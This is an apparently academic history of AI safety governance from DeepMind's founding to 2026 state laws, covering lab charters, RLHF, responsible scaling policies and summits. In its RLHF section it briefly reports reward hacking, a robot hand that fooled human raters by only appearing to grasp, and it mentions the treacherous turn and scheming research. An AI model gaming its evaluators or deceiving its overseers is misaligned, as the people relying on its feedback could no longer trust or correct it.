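Demis Hassabis announced DeepMind in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran and most AI researchers avoided. He spoke about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. The journalist Hal Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

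Hassabis founded DeepMind that November with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* quotes Legg as saying in 2011 that he thought human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would play a part in it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google was paying more than $500 million and had agreed to set up a board to make sure nobody abused the technology. According to one of Hodson's sources, the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave this board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might develop.

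On paper, a small board now had legal authority over a machine that did not yet exist. Three years later, the *Guardian* reported that DeepMind would not say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders were members, in which case they were partly overseeing themselves. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

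### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in December 2015, eleven months after the open letter on beneficial AI, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) described itself in its founding announcement as a non-profit research company to which donors had committed $1 billion. It mentioned the danger in only half a sentence, which said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Its main safeguards were openness and freedom from the profit motive. It would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's tax filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the company still wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

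In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effect on society, and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also expected to publish less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons.

The charter promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would itself decide whether a project qualified, which made the promise easy to avoid. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 omitted the promise.

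Staying at the cutting edge cost far more than donors were giving. Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI $30 million, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The non-profit's board stayed in charge. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the non-profit could override any commercial interest and cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

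That November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board never said that the dispute was about safety, but the episode showed that it could do little with its legal authority without the support of the people who built the models and paid for the computers.

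Anthropic grew out of an earlier disagreement at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded it in 2021. Amodei and another founder, Chris Olah, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of the Cambridge risk centre, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Venue shoppers usually take their issue to an existing institution, but Anthropic's founders built a new one. They also accepted OpenAI's premise that serious safety research needs the most capable models, so their company became another competitor in the race that OpenAI had warned about in its charter.

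### Training from human feedback

In April 2018, Jack Clark (2018), who later co-founded Anthropic, testified to Congress for OpenAI. He described AI safety as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable, and listed it last among OpenAI's contributions, after a program that could beat human champions at a video game. Five years later, OpenAI presented its product ChatGPT as an early example of its progress in making AI do what people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the technique that connects the safety research to ChatGPT.

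It responds to reward hacking, the problem illustrated by the cleaning robot that shuts its eyes. People can often recognise a good result even when they cannot define one in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that people can already judge a model's answer to a complex request more easily than they can write a good answer themselves.

Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), a group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei and Legg, showed how to use this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise and hard to define in code. The method has three steps:

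1. **People compare outputs.** A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that looks more like a backflip.
2. **A reward model learns their preferences.** This is a separate neural network that gives each clip a score, *r*. The researchers adjust it until its scores predict people's choices, using the formula: probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. With a three-point lead, it predicts 95 percent.
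3. **The main model trains against the reward model.** The robot tries many movements and learns to repeat those that score well. The reward model can score millions of attempts that no person has time to watch.

The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI also reported a failure in another simulation, where a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the people watching rewarded it because it looked right to them.

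OpenAI then applied the method to language. Its model GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions, as a web page might. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described a remedy. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate these. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, it trained the main model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. Without such a penalty, a model tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

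They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time when the two models were the same size. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

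InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias. When asked to be offensive, it was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. This changed the image of AI risk again. Making a model do what people want had been a research problem that a few academics and charities cared about. Now it was a large part of what made the product worth paying for, so companies had a commercial reason to hire people who could do it.

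The new image also mixed AI risk with other harms. The same round of training could make a chatbot politer, less prejudiced and less willing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would welcome this, since they argue that AI safety should cover every harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy. They complain that researchers tend to reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems. But the mixture made it easy to read too much into a well-behaved product, which is weak evidence about the older worry. The training method works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. The robot hand had already fooled its judges by accident, and Bostrom's treacherous turn describes a machine that would do so deliberately.

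Researchers knew this, and several looked for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one test, called sandwiching, which uses a subject that the model knows better than an ordinary person but not as well as an expert. The ordinary person tries to get good answers out of the model, and the expert then checks how well that worked. Researchers hope that methods which pass this test will also work in the most important case, where no human expert is good enough to check the answers and the test cannot be used.

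### Safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy to address when a model has become too dangerous to release, which a company can't determine through training on human feedback. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's promises as "if-then" commitments. If tests showed that a model had reached a certain capability, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a dangerous weapon, then the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, because nobody yet knew what the models would be like.

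Anthropic also hoped that other companies might copy the policy, and that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold might persuade governments to act. The first hope largely came true. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By early 2026 eleven other companies had one, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

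The frameworks turned the danger into something a company could measure. Bostrom had asked what a superintelligent machine would want, but a company could test whether its latest model gave someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon. Its engineers could then plan around the result, and its board could vote on how to respond.

The policy also had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, which included classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the policy made it develop the classifiers. That is its own judgement, but the company did add a costly safeguard that many customers had not asked for.

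Measuring the risk turned out to be harder than the if-then format implied. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that can answer questions about a pathogen may not be able to help a novice produce one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but while it was uncertain itself, it had little chance of convincing a government that a model had crossed a risk threshold.

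### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under its original policy, Anthropic would have to stop if a model became too capable before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment.

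Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest standards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

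The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the level 3 safeguards whatever its competitors do, but protection against theft by most states, which the old policy would have required at a higher level, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

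Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has good safeguards and its own are worse. Neither condition covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and when the danger might also be greatest.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They pointed out that the old promise was never absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a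 threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a promise it would not follow. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

Zvi Mowshowitz described harsher reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reporting that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to get free when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause matters only when pausing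 is expensive, so the expense is a weak reason for dropping it. The argument about careless rivals is stronger, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than they are, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, and it delayed a training run later that year. But the change shows how a company differs from the venues that Baumgartner and Jones studied. Nobody could abolish the new nuclear regulator without going back to Congress, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting a trust that the company set up. By late May, Anthropic had revised the new version of the policy three times.

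### Whether the labs held a policy monopoly

The labs had something like both parts of a policy monopoly, restricted entry and a powerful supporting idea.

Cost kept most outsiders away from the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Less than a decade earlier, a researcher could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, which a university could afford. The best models were also closed, so outsiders could question them but not examine their inner workings. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers felt they had to join a company to work on such models, though some employees reported having little more access than academics.

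This restriction was looser than the joint committee's control of nuclear power, because anyone with enough money could enter the field. Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek released capable models that anyone could download and study. The cost of computing kept out critics and scholars much more effectively than it kept out competitors.

To support their position, the labs argued that safety research needs the most capable systems. OpenAI had said in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge, and in 2023 it wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic used a similar argument to explain why it should not pause alone. The argument is partly right, because nobody can study how a model behaves when it recognises a test until a model can recognise one. But Christiano and colleagues developed training from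 human feedback on simulated robots and old video games. Even if researchers do need the best models, companies could give outsiders access to them, so the argument does not show that every group worried about safety has to build its own.

It was convenient because it let a lab answer anyone who asked it to slow down by saying that this would hand the lead to someone less careful. Transformer calls this "safety-washing" and contrasts the labs with the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous. The labs said openly that their product might be dangerous, then offered themselves as the people to make it safe.

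This also made the idea a poor defence of a monopoly. The hopeful image of nuclear power had given outsiders no reason to interfere, but a company that says its product could be catastrophic gives every legislature a reason to take an interest. OpenAI wrote that it would act as though the risks were existential, that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits, and that governments should have insight into large training runs. Anthropic wrote that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough.

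Of all the criticisms of the labs, the claim that they control what their researchers publish relies most on anonymous sources. As early as 2019, DeepMind researchers told Hodson that they had to get through layers of internal approval before submitting a paper. The company believed it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Transformer reports that controls generally tightened around 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI were turning their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

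The labs had reasons for secrecy besides public relations. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards can help people do it, and a description of a better training method helps competitors. But the same rules let a company hide an embarrassing result, and an outsider who sees only the published papers cannot tell which reason applied. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that companies' influence goes further, with the power and wealth of a few industrialists limiting what can be said even in mainstream computer science publications.

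The special issue of *First Monday* that Burrell and Metcalf introduced included the best-known study of the field's closed culture, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They looked at four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. One of these groups was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, get career advice from the same network, take a job at a lab, and then read papers on the community's own forums. Each step makes the shared assumptions seem more obvious, and the members end up in companies, universities and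 policy organisations.

A study of this kind can explain why a belief spreads within a group, but it cannot show that the belief is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues did not claim that it could, and argued that people need to understand the culture to evaluate its claims. Their study also points to a different kind of monopoly, because the closed community they describe spans the labs and extends well beyond them. Its members could dominate the discussion of AI risk even if the companies did not.

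Transformer makes a related complaint about the field's distance from universities. Many safety researchers publish on their own forums without formal peer review. Krueger once listed the reasons they gave him for avoiding academic venues, and the first was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Some researchers have compared recent studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists were too ready to see what they hoped to find.

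Universities were partly responsible for the separation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would stop getting funding and could not support as many students. Slow academic publishing also contributed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields.

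Apollo is one of several non-profits that study the labs' models without belonging to a lab. Others include Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR, which tests what frontier models can do. They hire their own staff and choose their own questions, which counts against a complete monopoly by the labs. But they are less separate from the labs than their legal status suggests. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it began as a project of an institute that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Much of the sector's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which still published the criticism.

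By early 2026, the labs had almost exclusive control over decisions about their own models, though they had never controlled the debate about them. Outside testers could publish criticism of any model they could access, but they still needed the developer's permission to examine one before its release.

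## 2023 to mid-2026: governments take up the risk and then recast it

In 2022 the frontier labs had no rival for authority over AI risk because no government was trying to exercise that authority. Governments had been writing plans for AI for years but had barely mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in them.

### Washington's agenda before ChatGPT

The White House considered the danger at least once, in its October 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have little impact on current policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal strategies, budgets and reports on AI from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all. He coded paragraphs for the problems, solutions and events they mentioned, and for three "frames" (a term close to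 policy image): innovation, ethics and geopolitics.

Innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 of the documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The "problem" officials raised most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Ethics came up at least once in 57 documents, but often as a means to growth, since people who distrust AI will be slow to adopt it. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning about AI in the press since 2014, but Schiff found such concerns "hardly present" in the documents. These counts are rough, because Schiff coded all the documents himself, and they mostly leave out Congress.

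Members of Congress paid more attention to ethics, at least on Twitter. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected 1,477 of their tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 and found the innovation frame in 417, the ethics frame in 413 and competition with other countries in 187. He had no category for catastrophe, but he adds in a note that an "AI safety" frame became popular later.

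Hardly anyone in Washington had argued that AI risk needed attention, so policymakers there had not rejected the argument. Schiff's first study suggests that broad worries about technology tend not to lead to government action because each agency interprets them through its own remit. The road-safety regulator, for example, can deal with self-driving cars but not with inequality. No agency had a remit that covered machines escaping human control.

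### From the pause letter to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on beneficial AI, published a far blunter one. The signatories asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. They warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's 2026 critical review, *AI going rogue?*).

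No lab paused, but the letter also took the issue to a new venue, because its signatories had called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. On 30 March, people in the room laughed when a reporter asked the White House press secretary about a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone on Earth would die. In the same week the British government published its plans for AI, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which mentioned existential risk only in passing.

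The warnings became harder to laugh off on 1 May 2023, when the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, highlighted his regret over his life's work and his fear of "bad actors". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before expanding it further. When Arthur Samuel answered Norbert Wiener in 1960, he had the authority of having written the program under discussion. Now one of the people who had invented the technology was raising the alarm. Other pioneers, notably Yann LeCun, still disagreed, but critics could no longer dismiss the worry as a misunderstanding by outsiders.

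On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It had no bill to consider and was claiming a new subject, as other committees had once done with nuclear power. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and he proposed a new agency to license the most capable models. Legislators can support regulation more easily when the head of the leading company asks for it, and senators from both parties were receptive.

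On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it. The last three could not easily have signed a call to stop training models, but this statement committed them to nothing in particular. The 2015 letter had been just as easy to sign, but the new statement mentioned only the worst possible outcome of AI.

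Politicians could now repeat a one-sentence warning backed by the field's best-known scientists. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said the next day that his government was looking at it very carefully, and a week later he announced a summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues note with some dismay.

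President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of 25 official, scientific and press texts, found that the order's language was mainly about managing risks, with little about enemies or emergencies. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs. But Biden also claimed binding authority over part of the labs' work, using a law from the Korean War to make companies report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations and share the results of their safety tests.

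The summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later. China and the United States were among the signatories of a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The institutes were closer to expert venues inside government than to regulators. They could hire researchers and test models, but they could not block a release, and they depended on the companies for early access.

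Better models made the episode possible, but the sequence of letters, hearings and announcements seems to have determined how quickly governments moved and which danger they talked about. Without this positive feedback, everyone involved might still have reached the same conclusion independently after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the timing makes that less likely. GPT-4 came out before the pause letter, and in November OpenAI's models were still the best available, with only modest improvements. Official attention changed far more than the technology did in those eight months. Politicians also borrowed the scientists' wording, which is hard to explain if they were all responding separately to the same models.

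### Did extinction crowd out everything else?

Many researchers who worked on AI's existing harms disliked this turn, and their complaint was older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One said that Max Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's thought experiments are easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

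In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's centre on existential risk, replied that the editors had ignored a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He argued that with everyone's life at stake, critics would need to be extremely confident to set the danger aside, and he doubted that *Nature* had the expertise for that. He saw no reason not to study both present and future risks.

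Price's rule is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not answer the complaint that hearing about extinction distracts people from other concerns. That complaint is a factual claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

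The researchers took real news headlines and opening paragraphs and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about catastrophic risks, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated all three.

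Headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. There was no matching drop in concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment that concern rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

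One result hinted at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing several hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, and Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

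The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a person can only worry a fixed amount and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But critics were mostly concerned about institutions. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has few days for hearings, while no participant in the experiments had to choose which subject to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Baumgartner and Jones's account of limited attention gives the critics some support, since one harm could displace another on Congress's agenda even if no voter became less worried about either.

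Governments' actions in 2023 suggest that the displacement was limited. Biden's order covered both kinds of harm at length. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice-President Kamala Harris asked in a London speech whether an old man's loss of his health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". Fifteen months later a safety institute did drop bias from its work, but its government justified this on grounds of security and crime, and by then hardly any ministers were talking about extinction.

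### Opportunity, race and security

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement to report large training runs. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost much less to train. Three days later, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

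The next big summit, held in Paris that February, had "action" in its title instead of "safety", and President Macron used it to announce more than €100 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had not come to discuss AI safety, the subject of the earlier conference. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", he said. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites his words as a sign of how far policy had shifted. About 60 countries signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said that the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

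The image of a race with China predates 2023. Boine (2026), in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, traces it to matches of the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. By 2018 *Wired* was describing an "AI Cold War", and in 2021 a commission set up by Congress warned at the start of its final report that America was unprepared.

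Boine points out that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, and that it appeared while many countries, Canada first among them, were publishing AI strategies. She argues that the Cold War story made export controls and investment bans feel natural and made cooperation on safety seem naive. The story was also partly self-fulfilling, because American restrictions gave China a reason to become self-sufficient. Her account of the Go matches is less secure. A government is unlikely to write a national strategy in two months, so the defeat of Ke Jie can at most have affected the plan's ambition and timing. But she is right that officials were already using the race story years before ChatGPT. Vance and Trump were returning to something close to the agenda that Schiff had found in the documents of 2016 to 2020. They again put growth first, but gave much more prominence to rivalry with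 other countries.

The new image of security was closer to the old worry than "opportunity" was. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of treating something as a security matter. An official who speaks of a *threat* names an adversary and asks for exceptional measures, while one who speaks of a *risk* describes conditions that might lead to harm and asks for precautions. They also found that scientific organisations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity, which calls for cooperation between rivals. But once a government sees the danger as China taking the lead in AI, the same facts about powerful models become a reason to build them faster.

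The Trump administration's actions are hard to reconcile with the view of some critics of existential-risk talk that the existential-risk agenda moved to the centre of American policymaking. Bareis and colleagues attribute this move to Musk's alliance with Trump and Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. But Andreessen had campaigned against AI safety rules, and Vance dismissed the subject in Paris.

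India held the fourth summit in the series in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers chose "People, Planet and Progress" as the themes and set up seven working groups, only one of them on safe and trusted AI. The others' subjects included skills, science, economic growth and access to computing power. These priorities made sense for many poorer countries, which worried more about being left out of AI than about AI escaping control. But the summits had begun in 2023 as a venue for catastrophic risk, and by the New Delhi meeting the hosts had made it one item among many.

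### Washington and the states

Congress held many hearings on AI after Altman's but passed no law on catastrophic risk, so advocates of regulation went to California, where most of the frontier labs have their headquarters. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage and keep the means to shut them down, and the state could have sued developers whose models caused such harm. Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing alarmist, and quote a description of the bill as aiming to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

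OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, which was not producing any. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. That month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes.

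Newsom also asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement and the special liability for disasters. Instead, large developers must publish a safety framework, of the kind most of them already had, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. Companies could previously abandon their frameworks at any time, but now they must have one and can be fined for not following it.

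By then the labs' allies had tried to close the state venue. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy, and governors and attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their powers. Advocates of laws on catastrophic risk benefited from a coalition formed mostly around other harms. In December Trump tried another venue and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

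New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that month, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report a critical safety incident within only 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

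This copying was new. In a study of state AI bills up to 2022, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi found no sign that states were following their neighbours, as they often do in other fields. In a podcast interview, Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), he said he expected copycat laws to come later. Copycat laws on frontier models came within a year or so, probably because legislators had a short text that a governor had already signed and some of the companies had accepted.

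### How AI became partisan

Both parties had been open to regulating AI at first. In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states. Sixty-five percent thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. Only about 2 percent of those invited replied, so the percentages are approximate.

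The researchers also followed four state laws through their hearings and votes. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican introduced a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. After meeting resistance, they argued that nobody could see how it reached its scores. The legislature removed the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement for public access to its workings, and passed the bill unanimously. One of the bill's main backers was the trade association for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened.

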